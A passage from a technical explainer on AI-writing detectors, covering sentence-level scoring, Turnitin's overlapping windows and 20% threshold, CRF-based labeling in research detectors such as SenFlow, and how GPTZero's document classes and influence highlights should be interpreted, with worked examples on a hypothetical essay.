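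The confusion is understandable because the same white paper introduces perplexity and burstiness as the simplest measures of how AI writing differs from human writing, and Turnitin says it trains its classifiers to detect differences in word probability. The classifier may well have learned something that resembles perplexity. But an online perplexity calculator does not run Turnitin's test, so a reviewer who pastes in a highlighted sentence cannot use a high result to clear the student or a low one to confirm the highlight.

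### Comparing a sentence with a chatbot's answers

Quidwai and colleagues' method, described in *Beyond Black Box AI-Generated Plagiarism Detection* (2023), uses the assignment question, which most detectors ignore. It rewords the question in several ways, gives ChatGPT each version and collects the answers. It then looks for the generated sentences that most closely match each sentence in the student's answer.

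The comparison starts by turning each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the student's sentence is (3, 4) and ChatGPT's is (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24. Each list has a length of 5, since 3² + 4² = 5², so the similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96. A sentence at (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0 to the student's.

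A reviewer can inspect the result more easily than a bare score because it includes a generated sentence to compare with the student's. However, the generated sentence should not be treated as a source, since the student may never have seen it. People who answer the same factual question often write similar sentences. For example, anyone explaining why London built its sewers is likely to mention the smell of 1858 and Parliament's reaction. Such overlaps may partly explain why the method was less accurate on single sentences than on whole answers.

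The method also dates from early 2023, when a detector's developer could reasonably guess that a student had pasted the question into ChatGPT. A student who supplies a current chatbot with lecture notes, a draft and a list of points to make will get answers that the question alone would not produce.

### Why one sentence is weak evidence

A short calculation with invented figures shows how much the number of words matters. It assumes that the mean log-probability per word is 0.3 higher in AI text than in human text, and that the log-probabilities of single words have a standard deviation of 2. It also assumes that the words are independent, so one surprising word does not make the next more or less likely to be surprising.

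The mean over n words then varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 2 / √n, known as the standard error. For a 20-word sentence, the standard error is 0.45, and the human and AI averages are only 0.3 / 0.45 = 0.67 standard errors apart. For a 400-word essay, the standard error is 0.1 and the averages are 3 standard errors apart.

The table shows the consequences if the means follow a bell curve. The error rate is calculated with the threshold halfway between the two averages, so the detector is wrong about human and AI texts equally often. The last column uses a stricter threshold, at which the detector wrongly flags only 1% of human texts.

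| Words | Gap in standard errors | Error rate with the halfway threshold | AI texts caught with the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 | 37% | 5% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 23% | 20% |
| 400 | 3 | 7% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 1% | 99% |

If a student wrote all 40 sentences of the sewer essay, at 20 words each, the halfway threshold would wrongly highlight about 15 of them. The strict threshold would wrongly highlight fewer than one on average, but it would miss 19 out of every 20 AI-written sentences.

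Assuming that words are independent is optimistic, because words in the same text share a subject and an author. Some people write more predictably than others, and extra words do not average that difference away. If texts also differ in their underlying predictability, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error rate for a 20-word sentence barely changes, from 37% to 38%, but the rate for a 400-word essay rises from 7% to 25%. Longer texts reduce errors less than the table suggests if a student's normal style resembles a chatbot's.

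### Results on real sentences

In tests, scores for single sentences range from fairly good to no better than chance, depending on how the AI text was produced. In *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection*, Luo, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured how well mean log-probability ranked sentences within individual documents that contained both human and AI sentences.

The AUC was 0.91 in documents that a person began and GPT-3 continued. In a collection where writers and a model took turns, it was 0.80 for telling human sentences from AI ones, but 0.65 for telling human sentences from those that a writer and the model produced together. The invented figures in the calculation above correspond to an AUC of about 0.68 for 20-word sentences, which is too low for these purely generated sentences and about right for the co-written ones.

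Luo and colleagues also tested a detector that measures how much word probabilities fluctuate, on the theory that people choose unexpected words more often than models do. It was worse than mean log-probability at separating purely human from purely AI sentences, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with 0.84. A single sentence may contain too few unexpected words for a stable measurement. On the co-written sentences, the detector did better than mean log-probability, with an AUC of 0.70.

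Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) got much worse results in a harder test, reported in *HACo-Det*. They had four models paraphrase blocks of text in 11,200 human-written news articles, stories, scientific papers and Wikipedia entries, usually 10 to 15 sentences at a time, using prompts designed to make the new text hard to detect. They then adapted existing detectors to label every word as human or AI, and gave each sentence the label that most of its words received.

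One of the detectors was DeBERTa, a language model that the researchers trained on part of the collection. The table gives results for sentences. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives the human and AI classes equal weight. For the last column, they used three kinds of writing to train the detector or set its threshold, and tested it on the fourth.

| Detector | Macro-F1, same kinds of writing | AUC, same kinds of writing | Macro-F1, new kind of writing |
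|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.497 | Not applicable | 0.492 to 0.498 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.444 | 0.511 | 0.356 to 0.560 |
| DetectGPT | 0.459 | 0.501 | 0.403 to 0.441 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.533 | 0.510 | 0.432 to 0.552 |
| DeBERTa | 0.966 | Not available | 0.904 to 0.964 |

The detectors based on word probabilities did little better than guessing. Fast-DetectGPT, the best of them, flagged 36% of the human sentences and 44% of the AI ones. Only about 35% of its flags were correct, compared with 30% for random labels. Mean log-probability caught 78% of the AI sentences but also flagged 70% of the human ones. Calculating the statistics for whole sentences, without the vote, made no significant difference.

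The gap between these results and those of Luo and colleagues probably has two causes. First, the models in HACo-Det paraphrased human sentences, so a person supplied much of the content and some of the wording. Second, ranking sentences within a single document removes the differences between writers and subjects that made detection so much less accurate in the calculation above. A detector that applies one threshold to every student's work doesn't have that advantage.

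DeBERTa wrongly flagged about 2% of human sentences in the kinds of writing it was trained on. On unfamiliar kinds, its macro-F1 fell but stayed above 0.9. That drop understates the rise in false positives, to about 8% of human sentences in scientific papers and 10% in stories. In a 40-sentence essay written entirely by a person, a 2% rate would produce about one false highlight, and a 10% rate about four.

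Changing how AI had revised the text hurt detection more than changing the subject. Su and colleagues trained DeBERTa on HACo-Det and tested it on an older collection that mixed human and AI text differently, then swapped the two collections. DeBERTa performed poorly both times. When they trained only the final layer, which assigns the labels, and left the rest of the model unchanged, its macro-F1 fell from 0.966 to 0.597, so most of its success depended on adapting the whole model to HACo-Det. HACo-Det contains no student essays, and its AI text comes from models released by 2024. A detector trained on other data could score much lower than 0.966 on coursework.

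DeBERTa also processed more than one sentence at a time. It labeled the words in passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and its sentence-level scores generally improved with longer passages.

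## Scoring a sentence together with its neighbours

A single sentence gives little evidence of who wrote it, so many detectors that score individual sentences also use the surrounding text. This helps because a student who copies from a chatbot will often copy several sentences at once, so a doubtful sentence in the middle of generated text is probably generated too.

A detector can use this pattern by scoring overlapping windows of consecutive sentences, each as one unit, and averaging the scores. It can also choose the labels of all the sentences together. Both methods work best deep inside a long passage by one author and make more mistakes where the author changes.

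### Turnitin's overlapping windows

The detector that Turnitin described in its 2024 white paper never scored a sentence directly. It worked in five steps:

1. The detector took a window of about five to ten sentences at the start of the document.
2. The classifier gave the whole window one score between 0 and 1.
3. The window moved forward by one sentence and the classifier scored it again, and so on to the end of the document.
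4. For each sentence, the detector calculated a weighted average of the scores of all the windows that contained it.
5. If this average was above a threshold, the detector labeled the sentence AI.

The white paper does not give the weights or the threshold. Turnitin said it chose the threshold to catch as many AI sentences as possible while flagging as few human ones as possible, and that the value differed between model versions. The second highlight colour, which Turnitin dropped in August 2026, came from another model that averaged its window scores in the same way.

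Under this method, sentences at the edges of a document benefit less from averaging. With five-sentence windows, the first sentence of an essay appears in one window and the fifth appears in five. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives the first window 0.60 and correctly gives the next four 0.10. The fifth sentence averages 0.20, but the first keeps its 0.60. This may partly explain why Turnitin's detector initially produced false positives in opening and closing sentences, which the company tried to reduce by changing how it combined the scores there.

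Short documents have a similar problem. Turnitin warns that its prediction for a text of only a few hundred words will be mostly "all or nothing", because a single window covers the text and there are no other windows to average. If a student writes half of a 300-word reflection and a chatbot writes the rest, Turnitin may highlight all of it.

### The sewer essay in five-sentence windows

A simplified version of the method shows how it scores sentences near a change of author. Suppose the student wrote the first 15 sentences of the sewer essay, a chatbot wrote sentences 16 to 25, and the student wrote the rest. Suppose also that a perfect classifier gives each five-sentence window a score equal to its share of AI sentences, and that all windows count equally.

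Five windows contain sentence 15, which the student wrote:

| Window | AI sentences in it | Window score |
|---|---|---|
| 11–15 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 12–16 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 13–17 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 14–18 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 15–19 | 4 | 0.8 |

The average is 0.40, although every window score is correct. For sentence 16, which the chatbot wrote, the five windows score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and the average is 0.60. The next table gives the averages for nearby sentences and compares them with those for an essay in which the chatbot wrote only sentences 16 and 17.

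| Sentence | Score if AI wrote 16 to 25 | Score if AI wrote only 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 14 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 17 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 18 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 19 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags exactly the right sentences in the essay with the ten-sentence block but misses both sentences of the short insertion. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the short insertion, but in the essay with the long block it also flags the student's own sentences on either side of the block, 15 and 26. This raises the document figure for that essay from the correct 25% to 30%.

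No threshold can classify every sentence in both essays correctly, because the student's sentence next to the long block scores higher (0.40) than the chatbot's sentences in the short insertion (0.36). At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag only the middle sentence of a three-sentence AI block, and the shortest block it would flag in full is four sentences long.

A student's own sentence scores highest when it is inside an AI passage. If the student had written sentence 20 and the chatbot the other nine sentences from 16 to 25, sentence 20 would score 0.80, compared with 0 in an essay written entirely by the student.

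Real classifiers do not simply calculate the share of AI-written sentences in a window, and Turnitin's weights may reduce some of this contamination. Longer windows would spread it to more sentences. With ten-sentence windows, sentences 15 and 16 would score 0.45 and 0.55, so a small error in the window scores could reverse their labels.

### Where Turnitin's false highlights fell

Seven weeks after the detector's launch, Turnitin (2023) published a count that fits this pattern. The company measured how far human sentences that the detector had wrongly highlighted were from real AI text.

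| Position of the wrongly highlighted sentence | Share of false highlights |
|---|---|
| Right next to AI text | 54% |
| Two sentences away | 26% |
| Three sentences away | 10% |
| Not near any AI text | 10% |

In the five-sentence example, the contamination falls similarly, from 0.40 to 0.24 to 0.12 over the first three sentences. Turnitin described the pattern as a correlation and did not give a cause, but averaging over windows would produce it.

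The count covers only the sentences that Turnitin got wrong, so a reviewer can't use it to work out how often a sentence next to AI text gets a false highlight. It also doesn't help a student who wrote the whole essay, because that essay contains no AI text and all its false highlights belong in the last row of the table.

The figures describe the first version of the detector. In October 2026, Turnitin introduced an English model to place such boundaries more accurately. It scores each sentence "based on the sentence in context with the surrounding text". Turnitin does not say in its guide how much surrounding text the model uses, how it uses that text, or how far errors at the boundaries have fallen. It still warns that in a longer mixed document it can be hard to tell exactly where the AI writing begins. Its warning about short documents also still refers to a single segment that has nothing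 to overlap with, so either the new model still uses windows in some form or Turnitin has not updated the warning.

### Choosing the width of the window

A wide window reduces noise but is more likely to include another author's text. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, express this trade-off in a formula. Their detector scores each token and averages the score with those of nearby tokens. The expected squared error of the average is at most:

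Δ²π² + 2κσ² / n

The terms have these meanings:

- Δ is the gap between the average scores of AI and human tokens.
- π is the share of the weight that falls on tokens by the other author.
- σ² is the variance of individual scores, a measure of their noise.
- κ is larger when nearby scores depend more strongly on one another.
- n is the effective number of scores in the average.

Widening the window increases n, which reduces the noise term. Once the window crosses a boundary, widening it also increases π, which increases the error from contamination.

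Averaging over five overlapping windows gives a sentence's own content a weight of 5/25, each adjacent sentence 4/25, and so on down to 1/25 for sentences four places away. Lu and colleagues call such weights triangular. For sentence 15 of the sewer essay, they give a π of 0.40 and an n of about 7.4. If all nine sentences counted equally, n would rise to 9, but π would also rise, to 0.44. For sentence 14, π would rise more, from 0.24 to 0.33.

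To test the method, Lu and colleagues divided human-written texts into blocks, kept the beginning of each block and had Gemma 2B, a small model, write the rest. The table gives results for 100 essays. Each figure is the median AUC for telling AI tokens from human ones within an essay.

| Method | Two-sentence blocks | Four-sentence blocks | Sixteen-sentence blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 0.571 | 0.557 | 0.525 |
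| 15 tokens, equal weights | 0.712 | 0.736 | 0.706 |
| 15 tokens, triangular weights | 0.699 | 0.770 | 0.735 |
| Width adapted to each token | 0.682 | 0.768 | 0.739 |
| Best width for each essay, chosen with the answers | 0.703 | 0.770 | 0.846 |

Averaging over only 15 tokens, less than a typical sentence, gave most of the improvement. Triangular weights did better than equal ones except when authorship switched every sentence or so.

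The adaptive method starts with a narrow window around each token and gradually widens it. At each step it calculates a range within which the true average probably lies. It uses the widest window whose range overlaps with the ranges of all narrower windows, because a sudden shift in the average suggests that the window has crossed a boundary. In the essays with long blocks, this rule did barely better than a fixed window of 15 tokens, although a well-chosen width would have raised the AUC to 0.846. On stories it came much closer to the best width.

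Averaging has the advantage of needing no training examples of mixed documents. On essays partly written by three newer commercial models, the adaptive method had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86. DeBERTa, the trained detector that did so well in the HACo-Det tests, had 0.74 to 0.83 after Lu and colleagues trained it on a collection made from Yelp reviews. The gap was wider on 1,445 stories and essays by volunteers who could accept, reject or revise suggestions from GPT-3. The adaptive method scored 0.765 on these, while DeBERTa scored 0.491, which is no better than guessing.

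Another approach, used in *LA-CPD* (2026), first divides a document at points where its statistics change, then labels each segment as human or AI and merges neighbouring segments that have the same label. The paper tests detectors on text that people wrote with GPT-5.5. SenPred, an older sentence-level detector included for comparison, had an F1 of only 0.086 for AI text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

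Finding a boundary does not show who wrote the text on either side. In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a set of tests on Chinese text, a change-point method called WCP marked about four boundaries per document. Documents with scattered AI sentences had about five real boundaries, and documents with one continuous AI passage had one. WCP matched the boundaries better in the scattered documents than in the continuous ones, but it was worse at identifying who wrote each sentence in them.

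### SeqXGPT and SenDetEX

With sequence labeling, a detector takes in the whole document and assigns a label to every word or sentence in it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SeqXGPT*, applied this idea to AI detection when most detectors still judged whole documents. Their detector, SeqXGPT, works as follows:

1. Four open language models each calculate the log-probability of every word, which gives four numbers per word.
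2. A network built from convolutions, a technique also common in speech recognition, looks for patterns in these numbers over spans of 13 words.
3. Further layers relate each span to the rest of the document.
4. A classifier labels each word, and each sentence gets the label that most of its words received.

The final vote discards information. A 20-word sentence with 11 words labeled AI gets the same label as one with all 20.

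Wang and colleagues tested SeqXGPT on documents in which a person wrote the first one to three sentences and a model wrote the rest, so each document had a single boundary between human and AI text, near the start. *Detecting AI-Generated Sentences in Human-AI Collaborative Hybrid Texts* (2024) argues that test collections should instead reflect the varied ways people write with AI, since a student may use a chatbot for one paragraph in the middle or for scattered sentences.

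*SenDetEX* (Jiang, Wu and Zheng, 2025) went back to classifying one sentence at a time but added context in a different way. The detector gives the three preceding sentences to a language model, has it write the next one, and compares the result's meaning with that of the sentence being classified. AI-written sentences tend to be closer to what the model produces. The detector combines this comparison with the probabilities of the words in the original sentence.

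SenDetEX had an F1 of 97.4 out of 100 on news stories partly written by DeepSeek-V3, and 95.6 without the comparison sentence. Removing that sentence lowered the F1 more on unfamiliar material, from 95.0 to 91.6 when Jiang and colleagues trained SenDetEX on news and tested it on fiction. Using more than three preceding sentences did not significantly improve the results.

Jiang and colleagues also made their test easier by keeping a human text whose gaps a model had filled only if its perplexity was lower than the original's. The AI sentences therefore tended to make the text more predictable, and many detectors use predictability as a sign of AI writing.

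### How a conditional random field chooses labels

SenFlow, the detector that Luo and colleagues released in June 2026, explicitly models the link between neighbouring labels. It runs the whole document through a language model once and represents each sentence by its meaning and the probabilities of its words. It then mixes each sentence's representation with those of other sentences in three rounds. In each round, adjacent sentences get full weight and those two places away get half, so information can travel up to six sentences through these positional links alone. SenFlow also links each sentence to the three most similar ones anywhere in the document. Training set the weights at 83% for position and 17% for similarity.

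The last stage is a conditional random field, or CRF, a method for choosing a whole sequence of labels at once. It gives every possible sequence a total:

total = e(y₁) + … + e(yₙ) + t(y₁, y₂) + … + t(yₙ₋₁, yₙ)

Here yᵢ is the label of sentence i, either human or AI. The e terms measure how well each label fits its own sentence, and the t terms measure how well each pair of neighbouring labels fits together. The CRF learns the t terms from training documents, where the author rarely changes from one sentence to the next, so it favours pairs with the same label, in SenFlow's case by a factor of about 2.5.

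For example, sentence 31 of the sewer essay has a score of 0.55. Suppose sentences 30 and 32 each score 0.10, so the evidence for "human" is 0.90 for each. Multiplying weights is easier than adding their logarithms and gives the same result. Each pair of neighbouring sentences gets a weight of 2.5 if their labels match and 1 if they differ.

- Human, human, human: 0.90 × 0.45 × 0.90 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 2.28
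- Human, AI, human: 0.90 × 0.55 × 0.90 × 1 × 1 = 0.45

The CRF chooses the first sequence, so it labels sentence 31 human, although a threshold of 0.5 would have labeled it AI. The same arithmetic shows what score a sentence needs when the labels of its neighbours are already settled:

| Neighbours | Score needed for the label "AI" |
|---|---|
| Both human | Above 0.86 |
| One human, one AI | Above 0.50 |
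| Both AI | Above 0.14 |

The CRF chooses all the labels together. A 40-sentence essay has about 1.1 trillion possible label sequences, too many to check one by one. The Viterbi algorithm instead goes through the essay sentence by sentence, keeping only the best sequence so far that ends in "human" and the best that ends in "AI". After the last sentence, it picks the better of the two.

Applying this rule to the scores in the sewer essay's report would have the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.7. The three isolated highlights would disappear and the block of eleven would remain. The rule also makes short insertions harder to catch. Suppose an insertion is surrounded by human text and all its sentences score the same. To be caught, the sentences must score above about 0.55 in a ten-sentence insertion and above 0.71 in a two-sentence insertion, while a single sentence must score above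 0.86.

### Results on MOSAIC

Luo and colleagues built MOSAIC, a collection of 16,000 documents, to test SenFlow. The documents are based on biomedical texts and news articles, and each has at most 20 sentences. In every document, they removed about 30% of the sentences, in one to three blocks, and had DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2 fill the gaps. They discarded results whose perplexity differed from the original's by more than 15 points. That limit is loose, since the originals averaged only 8 to 10. But average perplexity changed by less than 0.3 in three of the collection's four parts, and fell by 1.3 in the fourth, news articles completed by Kimi K2.

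The table gives macro-F1 scores. For the middle column, the detectors were trained on documents from one of the two generators and tested on documents from the other. For the last column, they were trained on one kind of writing, biomedical or news, and tested on the other.

| Detector | Familiar material | New generator | New kind of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.581 | Not tested | Not tested |
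| Binoculars | 0.667 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SeqXGPT | 0.806 | 0.736 | 0.762 |
| SenDetEX | 0.924 | 0.854 | 0.769 |
| SenFlow | 0.940 | 0.868 | 0.811 |

Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars scored each sentence separately with one threshold, which helps explain their low results. SenFlow came first in all three tests, but its lead over SenDetEX was small on familiar material. On a new kind of writing, every detector did worse, SenFlow's lead widened to about four points, and SenDetEX lost nearly all its advantage over the much older SeqXGPT.

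Removing the CRF lowered SenFlow's macro-F1 on familiar material from 0.940 to 0.931, and removing the links between sentences lowered it to 0.922. These small drops understate the value of context, because the language model's representation of each sentence already took the earlier ones into account.

Some of the detectors' success on MOSAIC may come from differences in sentence length that are an accident of how it was built. In the biomedical documents, DeepSeek's sentences averaged 13 words, compared with 27 for the human ones. Kimi's averaged 18, compared with 28 for the human ones, and every trained detector was worse at identifying Kimi's sentences. Luo and colleagues note that they did not isolate the effect of length from other differences between the models. If a chatbot polishes a student's sentences without shortening them, length would not help a detector identify them.

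Luo and colleagues argue that SenFlow does not simply exploit MOSAIC's block layout, because its lead grew on an unfamiliar kind of writing. But the unfamiliar documents had the same layout, with 30% AI text in one to three blocks, so this test can't show whether they are right. Their finding that SenFlow led SenDetEX whether a document had one, two or three blocks supports their argument better. They did not test documents with much more or much less AI text, or AI text that a person had revised. MOSAIC also contains no student essays.

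### Overextended blocks and missed insertions

Using context can prevent false flags on human sentences as well as cause them. In a MOSAIC news story about a fatal car crash, SenDetEX wrongly flagged two of the seven human sentences, both containing short, generic phrases. SenFlow labeled all ten sentences in the story correctly. Across the whole collection, the two detectors had similar error rates on human sentences that followed other human sentences, at 2.9% for SenFlow and 3.2% for SenDetEX. SenFlow's advantage was largest on the first AI sentence after human text, the hardest kind for both detectors, where its error rate was 5.7 percentage points lower.

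A second news story, about a man arrested in Maryland on terrorism charges, shows the opposite effect. Kimi K2 wrote sentences 2, 3 and 10.

| Sentences | Author | SenFlow | SenDetEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Human | Human |
| 2 | AI | Human | Human |
| 3 | AI | AI | Human |
| 4 | Human | AI | Human |
| 5–6 | Human | AI | AI |
| 7–9 | Human | Human | Human |
| 10 | AI | AI | Human |

SenFlow detected an AI block but placed it at sentences 3 to 6, three of which were human-written. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the CRF, which extended the block too far once it had started. That is probably only part of the explanation. SenFlow alone wrongly flagged sentence 4, but SenDetEX, which has no CRF, also flagged sentences 5 and 6, which suggests that those two resembled machine writing anyway.

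A detector can miss short insertions entirely. The detector in *C-HAT-Bench* that combines DeBERTa with a CRF found no boundary in 70.9% of documents with one short AI passage. Its F1 for locating boundaries in these documents was 0.004, compared with 0.341 when the AI passage was long. The paper concludes that the detector was missing the changes of author rather than placing them slightly wrong. A preference for unbroken runs of one label would have this effect, but the paper's figures do not separate the CRF's contribution from DeBERTa's.

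### Neighbouring highlights share their evidence

When a detector uses context, whether it highlights a sentence depends partly on the surrounding sentences. A block of eleven highlighted sentences is therefore not eleven independent findings.

Five-sentence windows can also produce a block of wrongly highlighted sentences. Suppose the student wrote the whole sewer essay, and the classifier scores every window 0 except those that begin at sentences 10, 11 and 12, which it wrongly scores 1. These windows share most of their text, so one formulaic passage could cause all three errors. Sentences 12, 13 and 14 appear in all three windows and each average 0.60, so a report with a threshold of 0.5 would highlight them.

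In 2023, Turnitin advised viewing the highlighted areas "in totality". This makes sense because the detector has more evidence about a passage than about any sentence in it. It also means that a student may not be able to account for a highlight by explaining the highlighted sentence. For example, if the student wrote sentence 15 and a chatbot wrote the next ten, sentence 15 could be highlighted because of sentences 16 to 19.

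## What the document percentage and the highlights mean in different tools

AI-detection tools give similar-looking figures that measure different things. Turnitin gives a percentage of sentences, while GPTZero gives its confidence that one label fits the whole text. *Inference API*, Pangram's guide for programmers who connect software to its detector, lists the fraction of the text in each authorship category. *AI detections*, SciSpace's programming guide to its detector for academic prose, lists a probability for each sentence.

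| Tool | Document figure | What the tool marks or scores in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | Share of evaluated sentences labeled AI | Sentences labeled AI |
| GPTZero | Confidence in one of three classes: AI, Mixed or Human | In an Advanced Scan, sentences that pushed the result toward AI or human |
| Pangram | Fractions of the text that are AI-written, AI-assisted and human | Windows of text, each with a degree of AI assistance |
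| SciSpace | Score from 0 to 100, with a label | Every sentence, with a probability |

### Turnitin's share of sentences

Take a simpler version of the sewer essay, in which 12 of the 40 sentences score 0.95 and the other 28 score 0.10. One way to combine the scores is to average them:

(12 × 0.95 + 28 × 0.10) / 40 = 14.2 / 40 = 35.5%

Another is to count the sentences that score above a threshold, here 0.5:

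12 / 40 = 30%

Turnitin's percentage is a share of this second kind. It is lower than the average here because it counts each of the 28 low-scoring sentences as zero, while the average counts each as 0.10, which adds up to 2.8 sentences.

The two figures can differ much more. If all 40 sentences scored 0.45, the average would be 45% and the share 0%. If they all scored 0.55, the average would be 55% and the share 100%. A share of 100% therefore doesn't mean that any sentence scored close to 1.

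A figure of 30% means that the detector labeled three sentences in ten as AI, not that there is a 30% chance the student used it. UW-Superior's guide for instructors says that the higher Turnitin's score, "the more likely the submission was generated or manipulated using AI". This is partly right, because Turnitin finds more false positives at low percentages, but the score is still a share of the text rather than a probability.

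The figure can also differ from the share of the text that is highlighted. If the 12 flagged sentences have 30 words each and the other 28 have 15, the flagged ones contain 46% of the words, but the figure is still 30%. In a report that is half prose and half bullet points, Turnitin could highlight all the prose and show 100%, even though half the page is unmarked.

### Why Turnitin hides figures from 1% to 19%

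If the detector had flagged only seven sentences of the sewer essay, the share would be 17.5%, and the reviewer would see only the asterisk. With eight, it would be 20%, and the reviewer would see the percentage and all eight highlights.

THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reported that in May 2023 Turnitin began putting an asterisk next to any score under 20%, while still showing the score. In July 2024, according to its release notes, Turnitin removed the numbers and highlights for these scores from new reports. Older reports still show the number beside the asterisk, so if two reviewers have equally low results, one may see a number and the other only an asterisk.

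The reason is that false positives are more common in this range. To see why they might be, suppose, using invented figures, that the detector wrongly flags 4% of human sentences and each error is independent of the others. About 80% of entirely human 40-sentence essays would then have at least one false highlight, but fewer than one in 5,000 would have the eight needed to reach 20%. Real errors tend to cluster because the detector judges neighbouring sentences on shared evidence, so more human essays would reach 20% than in this example.

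The rule also hides correct detections. It depends on the share of flagged sentences, not their number, so it affects long documents most. Turnitin would show three flagged sentences in a 15-sentence reflection but hide 190 in a 1,000-sentence dissertation. An asterisk therefore doesn't clear a student. It differs from 0%, which means Turnitin found no qualifying text likely to be AI-written.

Most submissions probably fall below the 20% line. In the detector's first six weeks, just under a tenth of 38.5 million submissions reached 20% or more, according to THE Journal.

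### GPTZero's confidence in a class

GPTZero classifies a whole text as AI, Mixed or Human, and its percentage is the detector's confidence in that class. According to GPTZero's October 2026 guidance, "100% AI" means high confidence that AI wrote the whole document, not that the detector labelled every sentence as AI-written. "100% Mixed" means high confidence that the text contains both AI and human writing, in whatever proportion.

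For the sewer essay, GPTZero might report "Mixed" with 90% confidence. This would be compatible with Turnitin's 30%, because GPTZero's figure is its confidence in the label, while Turnitin's is the share of the text it classifies as AI-written. A Mixed result also comes with a count of likely AI sentences, which the reviewer would have to check to see how much of the essay GPTZero classifies as AI-written.

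GPTZero's *How to Understand Your AI Scan Results* gives an example with probabilities of 4% AI, 57% mixed and 39% human. According to the detector, the text is most likely a mixture of AI and human writing, and the next most likely explanation is that it is entirely human. The percentages are not shares of the text, so "39% human" does not mean that a person wrote 39% of it.

Until January 2024, GPTZero had only two classes, AI and human. Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in their paper *GPTZero* that a 50% score from such a system is ambiguous. It could mean full confidence that AI wrote half the text, or 50% confidence that AI wrote all of it. With a Mixed class, the detector can report its confidence separately from the proportion of AI text.

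### How GPTZero produces its results

GPTZero doesn't calculate its document result from its sentence scores. According to Adam and colleagues, most of whom work at the company, a single neural network processes the text once and produces two outputs:

- three probabilities for the whole document, one each for Human, AI and Mixed
- one probability for each sentence that AI wrote it

The network learns both tasks together. During training, its total penalty for wrong answers is:

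L = L_d + αL_s

L_d is the penalty for errors about whole documents, L_s is the penalty for errors about sentences, and α sets how much the sentence errors count. Sentences have only two classes, human and AI, because there is no clear definition of a mixed sentence.

The AI class has three subclasses: text that AI wrote, text that AI wrote and then rephrased, and "polished" text, which a person wrote and AI then improved. By GPTZero's definitions, an AI result can therefore be correct for an essay that a student drafted alone and then polished with a chatbot. GPTZero's guidance is inconsistent on this point, because it calls "mixed" the correct result for the text in the 4%, 57% and 39% example, which was a human article that ChatGPT had polished. When Adam and colleagues tested 4,631 polished texts, the detector classed 4,175 as polished, 247 as otherwise AI, 205 as human and four as mixed.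 The guidance may describe an older version of the detector.

To build the training examples for polished text, Adam and colleagues measured how many characters each polished version shared with its original. They discarded versions that had changed too little, because the detector might confuse them with human writing, and versions that had changed so much that a model could have written them without the draft.

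If a document is too long for the network, GPTZero splits it into windows that do not overlap and combines their results. Adam and colleagues mention the average, the median and the maximum as possible methods but don't say which one GPTZero uses. The choice could change the combined result considerably. If three windows have AI probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95, the average is 0.35, the median is 0.05 and the maximum is 0.95.

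GPTZero's final step changes low-confidence AI and Mixed results to Human to reduce false accusations. This step adjusts only the document result, so an essay classed as Human could still contain sentences with high AI scores.

Adam and colleagues also tested whether the detector needed a Mixed class. They trained one version to treat mixed documents as AI and another to treat them as whichever class had more sentences. Both versions averaged the sentence scores and called a document Human if the average was below 1 − τ, AI if it was above τ, and Mixed if it was in between. A document's label can therefore depend on the choice of τ. The sewer essay, which averages 0.355, is Mixed when τ is 0.7, because its average lies between 0.3 and 0.7, but Human when τ is 0.6, because its average is below 0.4. On 40,000 documents, a fifth of them mixed, the version with its own Mixed class was the most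 accurate, though all three versions did about equally well on purely human and purely AI documents.

### Influence on a result and probability of authorship

Turnitin highlights a sentence because its score is above the threshold, while GPTZero's Advanced Scan highlights sentences that strongly affected the document result. Yellow sentences moved the result toward AI, green sentences moved it toward human, and a darker shade means a stronger effect.

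Adam and colleagues describe the method, called Deep Scan, which combines two techniques. Occlusion removes part of the text and measures how the result changes. Saliency finds the words that would affect the result most if changed.

The table gives an invented example based on occlusion alone. GPTZero gives the whole essay an AI probability of 0.90, and a sentence's influence is how much that probability falls when the sentence is removed.

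| Sentence | Probability that AI wrote it | AI probability of the essay without it | Influence | Highlight by authorship | Highlight by influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.89 | +0.01 | Yes | None |
| B | 0.45 | 0.78 | +0.12 | No | Yellow |
| C | 0.80 | 0.94 | −0.04 | Yes | Green |

Sentence A looks machine-written, but removing it leaves plenty of similar evidence in the rest of the essay. Sentence B is ambiguous by itself but completes a pattern that runs through the essay. Sentence C probably came from a model too, but it is less typical of machine writing than the text around it, so removing it makes the essay look more machine-written.

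The paper contains a real case like sentence C, in which a sentence written by GPT-4 lowered the AI probability of a document that GPT-4 had generated. Neither a green highlight nor a yellow one therefore proves whether a student or AI wrote the sentence. A sentence can also contribute to the result without being marked if its effect is no greater than that of the rest of the text.

To check the method, Adam and colleagues removed the most influential 5% to 50% of sentences from 100 documents and found that the AI probability fell. They accept that the sentences the method picks out may be correlated with the result without causing it.

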